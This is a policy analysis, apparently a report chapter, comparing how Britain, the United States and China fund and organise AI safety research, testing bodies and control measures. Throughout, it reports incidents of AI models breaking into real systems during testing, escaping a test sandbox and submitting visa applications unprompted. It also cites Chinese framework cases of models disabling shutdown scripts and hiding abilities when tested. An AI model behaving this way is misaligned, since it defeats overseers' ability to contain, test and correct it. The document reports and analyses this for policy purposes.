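The public cannot tell which companies cooperate. Google DeepMind had given the institute early access to Gemini 3, and in January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same for their latest models. Narayan replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Confidentiality may well make companies more willing to share, but it also protects any company that refuses, because the public won't find out.

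Pressure for a law has grown since then. In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In August, after the break-ins during testing, Narayan defended the voluntary system but would not rule out legislation, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). By October he was promising to legislate "wherever necessary". In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of legal powers over access among ten gaps in British AI safety.

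The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* warns against turning the AI Security Institute into a regulator, because companies might stop trusting it as an independent technical body. Engineers talk more freely to a visiting researcher than to an inspector who can fine their employer. But a separate regulator could hold the powers and ask the institute to do the testing, which would address most of this concern. Companies would still know that the regulator could see the test results, so their engineers would probably be somewhat less frank.

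A British law would also have limits, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there, but a company might respond by launching later in Britain or not at all. The institute needs no permission to study open-weight models, and in its own tests the best of these were only four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. It could fall back on studying them, but it would then be studying each danger several months after the developers had created it.

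Testing before release also misses models that a company uses only internally. The committee listed weak controls on internal use as another of its ten gaps, and the directors' letter suggests this one is urgent. If a company uses its most capable model for months to help build a successor before releasing the model, the institute could have excellent access to every product on sale and still miss the system most likely to escape control.

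## How does the United States combine the two?

Most of the companies whose cooperation the British institute needs are American, so no government is better placed than the US government to study the most capable models. Its current national programme is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025. Officials wrote in the introduction that the country was in a race for "global dominance" in AI, a line discussed in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025). According to the R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*, the plan has more than 90 policy goals under three pillars: faster innovation, more infrastructure, and leadership in diplomacy and security.

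### Safety research as a way to win

The passages closest to prevention research are in the innovation pillar, on the same list as removing red tape and getting the military to use more AI. One calls for breakthroughs in interpretability, control and robustness (keeping a system working when somebody tries to fool it). The White House justified this on practical grounds, saying that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes the model hard to predict and therefore hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake.

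The military motive does not make the research worse, because a tool that exposed a deceptive model would be as useful to a general as to someone worried about loss of control. But the motive also means that if the research succeeds, the armed forces will put AI in charge of more things, and a model needs that sort of access before it can do much damage. Researchers who made models somewhat more reliable could leave the country in more danger if commanders then trusted the models completely.

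The plan called for DARPA, the military research agency, to run a programme on all three subjects with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. It also recommended giving the subjects priority in the next national research and development strategy. The 2016 edition of that strategy had called for research on confining self-improving software.

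Under a separate passage on evaluation, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, was to write guidelines for federal agencies that test AI and to improve the science of measuring it. The Department of Energy and the NSF were to invest in testbeds, places to try out AI for farming, transport and health care. Most testbed work would fail the four-part test for prevention funding, because faults such as a tractor misreading a field are the manufacturer's problem.

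The White House attached no budget to Trump's AI plan. *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, by the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, was therefore too generous when it put "a call for major investment" in this research at the heart of the plan. In January 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) held a hearing with the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and one of its questions was how the White House was coordinating the agencies that had to carry out the plan.

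### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit, and put it inside NIST. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their major models before and after release. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025 but did not close the institute.

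In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute CAISI, four months after Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. CAISI would be the industry's main contact in government, make voluntary testing agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests for dangers to national security. It would also examine foreign models for hidden weaknesses and resist foreign rules that burdened American companies.

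Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Those are good subjects for a government tester, but the examples did not include loss of control. The break-ins of 2026 made it much harder to argue, as an official could have in 2025, that nobody had demonstrated that risk.

CAISI's tests of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, are typical of its work under the new mission. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The finding matters because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. It also suits the interests of CAISI's parent department, which promotes American exports.

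The centre exists because successive commerce secretaries have wanted it to. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, gives the centre its own section (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). A law would make it harder for a later secretary to abolish the centre or change its job again.

### What happened to the $55 million

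The explanatory statement attached to the spending bill for the 2026 fiscal year (October 2025 to September 2026) sets aside "no less than $55,000,000" for AI research and measurement science at NIST as a whole. It sets aside "up to $10,000,000" to expand NIST's AI work through CAISI, according to the text quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. Congress therefore did not give CAISI $55 million, although news reports have disagreed about this.

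So $55 million is a minimum for the agency, and up to $10 million of it can go to that expansion. An April letter from U.S. House members (2026) describes the $10 million as an allocation to the centre, which sounds more certain than the original wording. CAISI might also get some of the other $45 million, since it is part of NIST. The full $10 million would be only about half a percent of NIST's $1.85 billion.

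Congress still gave NIST more than twice what the administration had requested, which was $831.9 million in total, a cut of about $628 million (NIST, 2025). Legislators from both parties have supported the agency, and the House members asked for full funding again in 2027, citing interpretability, testing and security among their reasons.

| What the Action Plan asked for | Who should do it | Money |
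|---|---|---|
| Research on interpretability, control and robustness | DARPA, with CAISI and the NSF | No sum in the plan |
| Evaluation guidelines and measurement science | NIST and CAISI | At least $55 million for NIST's AI work in 2026, with up to $10 million through CAISI |
| Testbeds for farming, transport and health care | Department of Energy and NSF | No sum in the plan |

Evaluation therefore has the clearest funding of any part of the plan. It is also the most obviously useful part to companies, which want standards that customers will accept. Interpretability and control depend on what DARPA and the NSF choose to spend from their general budgets, which also fund many other things.

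### DARPA, the NSF and the Department of Energy

DARPA was already working on robustness before the plan. Its AI Quantified programme, begun in 2024, looks for mathematics that could guarantee what an AI system will and won't be able to do, an aim close to that of Britain's Safeguarded AI. Another programme, SABER, assembles teams to attack AI systems that the military might use in battle. Both could produce methods that help prevent a catastrophe, but the military has more immediate reasons to want them.

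The agency's AI Cyber Challenge is easier to judge. Teams built systems to find and repair flaws in widely used software without human help. In the final, in August 2025, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. Volunteers who maintain important software can benefit, because the systems write repairs and the finalists agreed to publish the systems. The challenge meets the four conditions better than much of what agencies call AI safety work.

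The NSF pays for most of the basic computer science research in American universities. In 2023 it started a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with $20 million planned, some of it from the charity Open Philanthropy. That is a respectable sum for university research but a small one for a federal agency.

Growth now looks difficult. COSSA, which lobbies for social science, found in its *FY 2026 Final CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) that the NSF's account for facilities and equipment was the only part of the agency to get more money in 2026. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Congress did add $30 million for the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and students computing power and data. Safety researchers can apply, and many of them would find computing time more useful than another grant, but they have to compete with everyone else who uses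 AI.

The Department of Energy runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it can do tests that no university could. Its National Nuclear Security Administration has worked with Anthropic since 2024 to find out whether Claude models reveal dangerous nuclear information. Together they built a classifier, a program that sorts worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic reported that it was 96% accurate in early tests.

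This is probably the clearest example of prevention research in the American programme, because it addresses a specific route to catastrophe and needs officials who know which facts are secret. The accuracy figure is less impressive than it sounds, since a patient attacker can rephrase a question many times, but a filter can still slow attackers down and alert the company to them.

### The Genesis Mission

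The Department of Energy's main AI project, the Genesis Mission, is instead meant to make American research more productive, and officials hope to double that productivity within ten years. Trump signed the order creating it on 24 November 2025, and the White House compared its ambition to that of the Manhattan Project. The department is to connect the supercomputers and data of its national laboratories, train AI models on scientific data, and build agents that suggest hypotheses and help to run experiments. The fields include biotechnology, nuclear energy, quantum computing and semiconductors. A $5 billion research initiative followed in 2026.

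The mission is to do science with AI. The order has security rules to keep data and computers away from spies, but it makes no agency responsible for studying how the new systems could cause a catastrophe or escape control. So it would be wrong to count the $5 billion as safety research, although some projects might help. Faster vaccine design, for instance, would limit the damage from an engineered virus.

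Biotechnology is also where the mission could most easily do harm. An AI agent that can plan experiments and direct a robotic laboratory would remove much of the hands-on difficulty that still keeps novices from making biological weapons. The mission's laboratories also employ people who understand that danger very well. Setting aside a few percent of the $5 billion for them to study it would provide more money than Congress gave NIST for all its AI work in 2026.

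Even if the department spread the $5 billion over ten years, it would spend 50 times as much each year as the most Congress offered for CAISI's expansion. Genesis makes the state a much larger builder of AI, though it is not a plan for the single government-run project to build superintelligence that some Americans have proposed.

### The order of June 2026

By spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could find and exploit serious software flaws on a large scale without help. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, these models changed the administration's mind about getting involved. The White House planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed the ceremony over worries about competitiveness. Trump signed the order in private on 2 June. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the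 final version gives the government 30 days to review a model before release, down from 90 in the first draft.

Trump's executive order directs officials to create a "classified benchmarking process" for models' hacking abilities and to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence and protects American secrets, will run the benchmarks. Developers can choose whether to take part.

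CAISI had already been testing models under the agreements it inherited, so *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, is not quite right to call this the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before deployment. The order did bring in an agency with far more money and hackers than CAISI.

The NSA has the expertise for this work, but its job also includes breaking into foreign computers. An analyst who learns that a new model can exploit a flaw has reasons both to want it repaired and to keep it secret. Classification also prevents university researchers from checking the tests or building on them.

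The larger weakness is that the tests measure hacking ability, so they would not detect a model that hacks poorly but misleads its operators or resists being shut down. A government review just before release also comes too late to prevent break-ins during a company's own testing.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 14 September, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). About a week later, he suggested that the Justice Department would watch the industry closely and said the government would now call AI "super intelligence". The new name covers AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026), so an American "super intelligence" policy may be about ordinary software.

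On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on the subject. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes it at length. Each company promised four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
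2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

This sensible structure is much like the one banks use and covers training as well as release. The companies also accepted that turning the steps into law might make sense, but for now nobody can enforce them. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in the Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

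Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It was to consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force took its first action before its first official meeting. An Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test, according to a State Department spokesman in Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026), and the task force's leaders responded by warning companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of such incidents.

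The task force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system through which companies report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks early. Good incident data would help researchers a lot, because they now rely mostly on what companies decide to publish, but it would help much less if only intelligence officials could read it.

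The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers evaluating risks in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The last of these is the closest the administration has come to requesting a study of loss of control. A committee report is not a research programme, but the American plan of 2016 was also written by science advisers, and Congress could at least use this one to decide which research to fund.

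Within about two months, Trump went from dismissing the danger of AI to accepting that there was something to manage, though his preference for letting companies manage it hardly changed. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave America far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" needing careful management, but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

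Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, expects the task force to let the six companies set up a body that writes safety standards for its own members, like the one for American stockbrokers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), Nguyen warned that nobody would trust the companies if they alone defined safety and judged themselves. Nguyen wants a national laboratory such as Sandia, or a federally funded research centre, to help decide what to measure. That would make good use of the Energy Department's expertise and give publicly funded researchers some influence over how companies test their models.

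The White House published the first deadlines on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By the end of that month, each company is to have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

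An auditor can easily check whether a test network is connected to the internet, but checking whether a model is aligned is much harder. Although the companies can hire auditors by New Year's Eve, the auditors will need methods that researchers have not yet developed, and the accord includes no money for developing them.

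## How does China combine the two?

Chinese officials have written about AI escaping human control since 2024, more strongly each year. They have published much less about research to prevent it. The national plans mostly cover industry, and most of the binding rules concern what chatbots may tell the public. A few institutes in Beijing and Shanghai do the research on catastrophe. Their scientists mostly work for state bodies but seem to have chosen the subject largely themselves.

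### Safety in the national plans

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The planners wanted AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable". In Chinese technology policy "controllable" often means not depending on foreign suppliers, so the phrase does not necessarily show an early concern about losing control of AI. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by Barnett and Scher's employer, MIRI, takes a more favourable view of the plan and dates China's willingness to work with others on AI governance to it.

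The "AI Plus" initiative, which the State Council launched in August 2025, aims to increase the use of AI. It targets more than 70% adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The risks listed in the State Council's guidance include opaque models, false answers and discrimination by algorithms, which are real problems but would not lead to catastrophe. In November 2026 officials promised detailed AI Plus plans for key industries, according to Securities Times' *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系，细化落实重点行业实施方案* (2026).

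The current five-year plan runs from 2026 to 2030. It proposes lighter ways to regulate, such as "sandboxes" in which companies try out products under supervision with some room for mistakes, as ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) reported. On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, explained how it would combine safety and development over those years. Zhou (2026), in *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？*, reported four lines of work described by Wang Ruomeng, one of the agency's officials:

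1. Speed up a basic law on AI, and set safety standards and ethical guidelines covering its "whole life cycle".
2. Give companies transition periods, advice on compliance, and sandboxes.
3. Get developers to disclose risks and to report incidents and security flaws.
4. Deal with effects on society, including lost jobs, deepfakes, privacy and emotional dependence on chatbots.

The first item, standards for the whole life cycle, matters most for catastrophic risk because it would cover training and testing, and the break-ins of July 2026 happened during testing. There is no single national AI law to attach these standards to yet, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) pointed out the next day. But Wang did not mention loss of control in any of the four items, and none is a research programme. The closest to research was better technology for tracing people who misuse AI.

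### The wording on loss of control

The language on loss of control comes mainly from another part of the government. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, has published three versions of its safety framework under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The framework is guidance, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. The first three rows below come from *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, and the last comes from the newest version of the framework.

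| Date | Who | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | The same could follow a sudden "leap" in intelligence. A new principle is "trusted application, preventing loss of control" |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping, in Shanghai | AI should "always remain under human control" |
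| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and people need to watch whether it will outrun their control |

The biggest change in the 2026 version is that it adds reported cases to what was previously only a scenario of loss of control. TC260 included a box of cases in which models disabled a shutdown script to keep working, hid their abilities when they noticed a test, or broke out of isolation into real systems. It also called for research on agreed norms for handling "catastrophic risks" from AI. This is the closest any of these documents comes to a national goal for prevention research, although norms are agreements about conduct, and a government also needs technical methods to carry them out. The same sentence makes innovation the "first priority" and preventing risk the starting point and end goal, so an official could cite it to support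 almost any decision.

The government issued the framework at the opening of its annual cybersecurity week, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Much of the framework's risk list fits that event because it concerns hacking, including hijacked agents, poisoned data and automated attacks.

The phrase "loss of control" can also refer to ordinary malfunctions. In May 2026 the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents that list "operational loss of control" beside data poisoning and software flaws. Under the guidelines, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from bad behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines would cover an agent that deletes the wrong files and, in principle, one that resists being shut down. Counting how often officials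 use the phrase would therefore exaggerate their concern about catastrophe.

### Rules on content and public order

China has far more rules on what AI may generate. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and, if the service could sway public opinion, to pass a security assessment. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 kinds of risk, beginning with political ones. A company must write at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must answer at least 90% of a sample acceptably. Under the same standard, companies should also pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but there is no test for any of this.

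The safety frameworks have the same mixture. In a newsletter, the Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research group that follows Chinese politics, highlighted the warnings in Framework 2.0 about disinformation that could "threaten social stability" and about people using AI to seize "discourse power", meaning influence over what the public discusses.

Some of the work on content could help with prevention. Engineers who can stop a model from discussing a banned political subject can use similar filters to block instructions for making a biological weapon, and regulators who already test models before release could add dangerous-capability evaluations. But a model can give acceptable answers and still misbehave as an agent. In August 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the sandbox in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it.

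### Who does the research

China's counterpart to the British institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which debuted around the Paris summit of February 2025. It is a network of existing universities and laboratories, and it mainly represents China in discussions with other countries. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces it to scholars, who organised it with enough official approval to speak abroad. That gives them some freedom over what they discuss, but they cannot require companies to provide models and have no large staff to test them.

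Its leaders worry about catastrophe. One, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, has said that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and has called for attention to existential risks. Another, Zeng Yi, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and long term. Zeng also signed that year's open letter asking for a pause in giant AI experiments.

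Zeng's own Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance does technical work. In February 2026 its scientists published *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for frontier risks. The list of contributors shows how close the institute is to the state, since 20 of the 21 belong to the institute and 18 to a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body. Most also belong to the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. The city government awards "key laboratory" status, and superalignment means aligning systems more intelligent than people. So at least one Chinese city officially supports a laboratory for superalignment, even though the national plans never mention that aim.

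The Shanghai AI Laboratory, also state-backed, builds large models and studies their dangers. In July 2025 it published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise concerned with catastrophic risk, and a second version followed in July 2026. The framework describes how developers can identify severe risks, set limits and decide what to do when a model approaches a limit.

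Some of the work has no obvious state role. In November 2026, five people from Concordia and three from the model developer Z.AI published guidance on open-weight models, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Z.AI grew out of research at Tsinghua University and says its mission is artificial general intelligence. It also wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a November post by the blogger jacquesthibs (2026). A developer trying to automate its own research has good reason to study how such a model might go wrong, but it would also decide whether the safeguards were good enough.

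### Yellow lines and red lines

The Shanghai laboratory's most useful public research applies its framework to real models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports the first results, which cover seven dangers: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research by AI, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. For each danger, the researchers considered where somebody might deploy a model, who or what might cause the harm, and which abilities would make it possible.

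They then set two limits. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a restricted release. A model that crosses the red line should not go into use at all, and its developer may have to stop working on it. Below both is a green zone, where ordinary monitoring is enough. The results were:

| Danger | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Hacking | No model crossed the yellow line |
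| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Deception | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Manipulation of people | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | The team could not rule out yellow for most models |

No model crossed a red line. That was mildly reassuring in 2025, but the hacking result is badly out of date, since models broke into real companies a year later. The team also chose the red lines itself, and setting them too high would make every model look acceptable. The design is still a good one for a government to copy, because it requires deciding beforehand what a bad result would mean.

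In February 2026 the laboratory published an update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, with harder hacking scenarios and tests of how well models persuade one another. It also added tests for "mis-evolution", in which an agent that builds up its own memory and tools gradually becomes less safe. This is worth studying because an agent could pass every test at release and change afterwards. The team also tested ways to reduce the dangers, which the first report had mostly not covered.

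The update covers five of the original seven dangers, leaving out biological and chemical weapons. Concordia ran the tests for those two in the first report, and they gave the least assurance. The laboratory may have done further work that it considers too sensitive to publish. If not, the omission is the most obvious gap in its programme.

### The Qiushi essay

On 16 November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published Qing Yuan's essay on global AI governance, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026). In the sentence that attracted most of the attention abroad, Qing wrote that frontier models already show "signs of breaking away from human constraints", and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and there could even be major risks "threatening human survival". Eleven days later the journal's editors reprinted the sentence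 word for word in an extract on their website, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (Qiushi, 2026).

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called Qing's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in an outlet as authoritative as *Qiushi*, which officials read to learn what the Party thinks. The regulator's earlier frameworks had treated AI's struggle for control as a hypothetical future risk, but Qing wrote that the first signs had already appeared. The term "intelligence explosion" also comes from Western writing on superintelligence, where it means AI improving itself faster and faster.

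There are reasons for caution, several of which appear in the post by jacquesthibs. The Chinese phrase, 智能爆发, can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The essay may represent the journal's view rather than a change of policy. Qing did not suggest slowing AI down. The sentence comes at the end of a paragraph that also covers deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons.

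Qing's remedies are much milder than the warning. The essay does at least call for research, recommending the development and sharing of technology for trustworthy AI, risk detection, tracing software flaws and spotting deepfakes. It also recommends starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, because trust between the great powers is low. That may be realistic, but cooperation on those subjects would do little about an AI system with goals of its own.

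The journal's website had been moving in this direction since the summer. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the commentary *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan, 2026) reported Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes control completely, and Yann LeCun's view that such fears project human behaviour onto machines. Zhong concluded that more and more people saw the risk as real, and blamed the break-in on America's market-led policy.

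### Sincere concern or self-interest?

China's leaders may genuinely fear an AI catastrophe. In his July speech, Xi asked for constant improvements in measures "to forestall loss of control". MIRI traces similar statements back to 2023, when China's ambassador to the UN said humanity must be able to "press the stop button". However, MIRI campaigns for an international halt and selected statements that suggest China might join one. Several of them, such as a premier's call for a global framework with broad consensus, do not mention catastrophe.

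Technical documents and private conversations provide better evidence because people have less reason to impress foreigners in them. TC260 would not need a box on models that cheat in tests if the purpose were only diplomatic. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) found that some influential Chinese policy experts were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in slowing development in response, but many others doubted that a slowdown was feasible or distrusted the motives of the American executives who proposed it.

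The other reading is that "safety" mostly means the security of the state and its standing abroad. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in her Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing's more immediate nightmare is people using AI to tear society apart. In April the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six kinds of threat to China in *Qiushi*, including subversion, separatism and espionage, according to Trivium China (2026), a consultancy. The article discussed AI in connection with warfare and the technology contest between great powers. In September Chen warned that American models endangered China's infrastructure.

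Diplomacy also explains some of the wording. TC260 lists other countries' export controls among the security risks of AI, because they can cut off the supply of chips and software. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September for a slowdown and tighter controls on chips for China, the foreign ministry described this as "fearmongering". Sheehan and Zhuang think the officials were reacting more to the attack on the Party than to the idea of slowing down. This is plausible, since the proposal would have used America's lead to restrain China first.

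According to Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026), Wang argued at the November briefing that AI safety needs international cooperation and said that a Chinese model had helped to deal with an international security incident. He was probably referring to the break-in at Hugging Face, which the company investigated with Z.AI's GLM-5.2. The Chinese government may believe this argument and also use it to promote Chinese AI. It has also used AI safety to promote its new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

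The two readings are compatible, and both are probably partly true. A party that puts control first has an unusually strong reason to fear a machine that nobody controls, but it can fear this without expecting it to happen. Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In the World Internet Conference survey, Qiao and colleagues similarly put current harms first and recommend "forward-looking assessment" of catastrophic risks.

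Spending would be better evidence than speeches, but the government has published no national total for AI safety research. Capability spending is only slightly clearer. A state-backed AI investment fund set up in January 2025 has about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion), and cities and state companies also spend large sums that nobody has reliably added up. The planning agency's figure of more than 10 trillion yuan for emerging industries by 2030 is a forecast of output, not spending, and includes much besides AI. Nobody outside the government can therefore work out China's ratio of safety to capability spending, whereas a rough estimate is possible for Britain.

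Open-weight models will be a harder test of China's priorities. Chinese models accounted for 17.1% of worldwide open-model downloads over the past year, ahead of America's 15.8%, according to figures in ifeng, and Wang promised to keep encouraging open development. TC260 acknowledges that developers cannot repair every copy of such a model. If the Shanghai laboratory or another state body found that a Chinese model had crossed a red line, stopping its release would lose the company customers and reduce the country's influence, so a decision to stop it would be much stronger evidence of sincere concern than another essay in *Qiushi*.

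## How much money and compute should prevention get?

Of the governments covered so far, only the United States and Britain publish enough to compare safety spending with total AI spending, even roughly. Each share below is the funding of a safety or testing body divided by a total for AI spending.

| Country | Money for safety | Total for AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, testing centre only | Up to $10 million for CAISI's expansion | $2.8 billion for AI research, 2026 | 0.4% |
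| US, whole standards agency | At least $55 million for NIST's AI work | $2.8 billion for AI research, 2026 | 2% |
| UK, 2025 plan | £240 million for the AI Security Institute | £2 billion | 12% |
| UK, with the October 2026 package | £360 million for the institute | About £2.6 billion | 14% |

The American total of $2.8 billion is the president's request for AI research across the federal agencies, from the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). Congress set the $55 million, so the two figures come from different budgets. The $55 million also leaves out DARPA, the NSF and the nuclear laboratories, and includes measurement work unrelated to catastrophe. The $2.8 billion probably includes some prevention research, but the council's AI category combines security and evaluation with work on making AI reason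 and plan better.

NIST's share depends on which total is used. Stanford HAI's yearly *AI Index Report 2026* counted about $5.9 billion of federal AI grants and contracts in 2024. Health and science agencies gave most of the grants. NIST's $55 million is only 0.9% of the $5.9 billion.

The British shares look much better partly because the total is narrower. It covers the government's main AI plan but omits AI projects that research councils and ministries fund from their own budgets. Stanford HAI counted $454 million in British public AI contracts in 2024 alone, though many of those figures are maximums that buyers may never spend. Britain probably still spends more than the United States. Spread over four years, £240 million is £60 million a year, more than NIST's $55 million and from a much smaller economy.

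All of these sums are tiny next to private money. Stanford HAI put private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025, nearly 50 times what the federal government awarded the year before. NIST's minimum is about $1 for every $5,200 of that private investment.

Companies also fund safety research, possibly more than governments do. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026, and it spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter, according to figures collected by Gan. Safety could therefore have accounted for as much as $330 million of that quarter's spending, six times NIST's minimum for a year. Even a third of that would be twice NIST's minimum.

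### A third, a fifth or a quarter

In 2024 Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and others called in the journal *Science* for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, arguing that safety research was lagging badly behind the technology. The fraction is a judgement about priorities, not the result of a calculation. "Ethical use" also covers much more than catastrophe, so a government could reach the target with fairness and privacy research alone. A third of the American request would be about $930 million, or 17 times NIST's minimum.

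In the best-known promise by a company, OpenAI pledged in July 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, after both its leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and Fortune reported that the team had never received close to the promised 20%.

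Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the promised compute would quickly have become a smaller share of its total, because the words "to date" fixed the amount in 2023. Suppose a company's compute doubles every six months, as Anthropic's spending on compute recently did. After two years the company has 16 times as much, and 20% of the original amount is 1.25% of the new total. A government that promises safety researchers a share of its national computers should therefore base that share on each year's total capacity.

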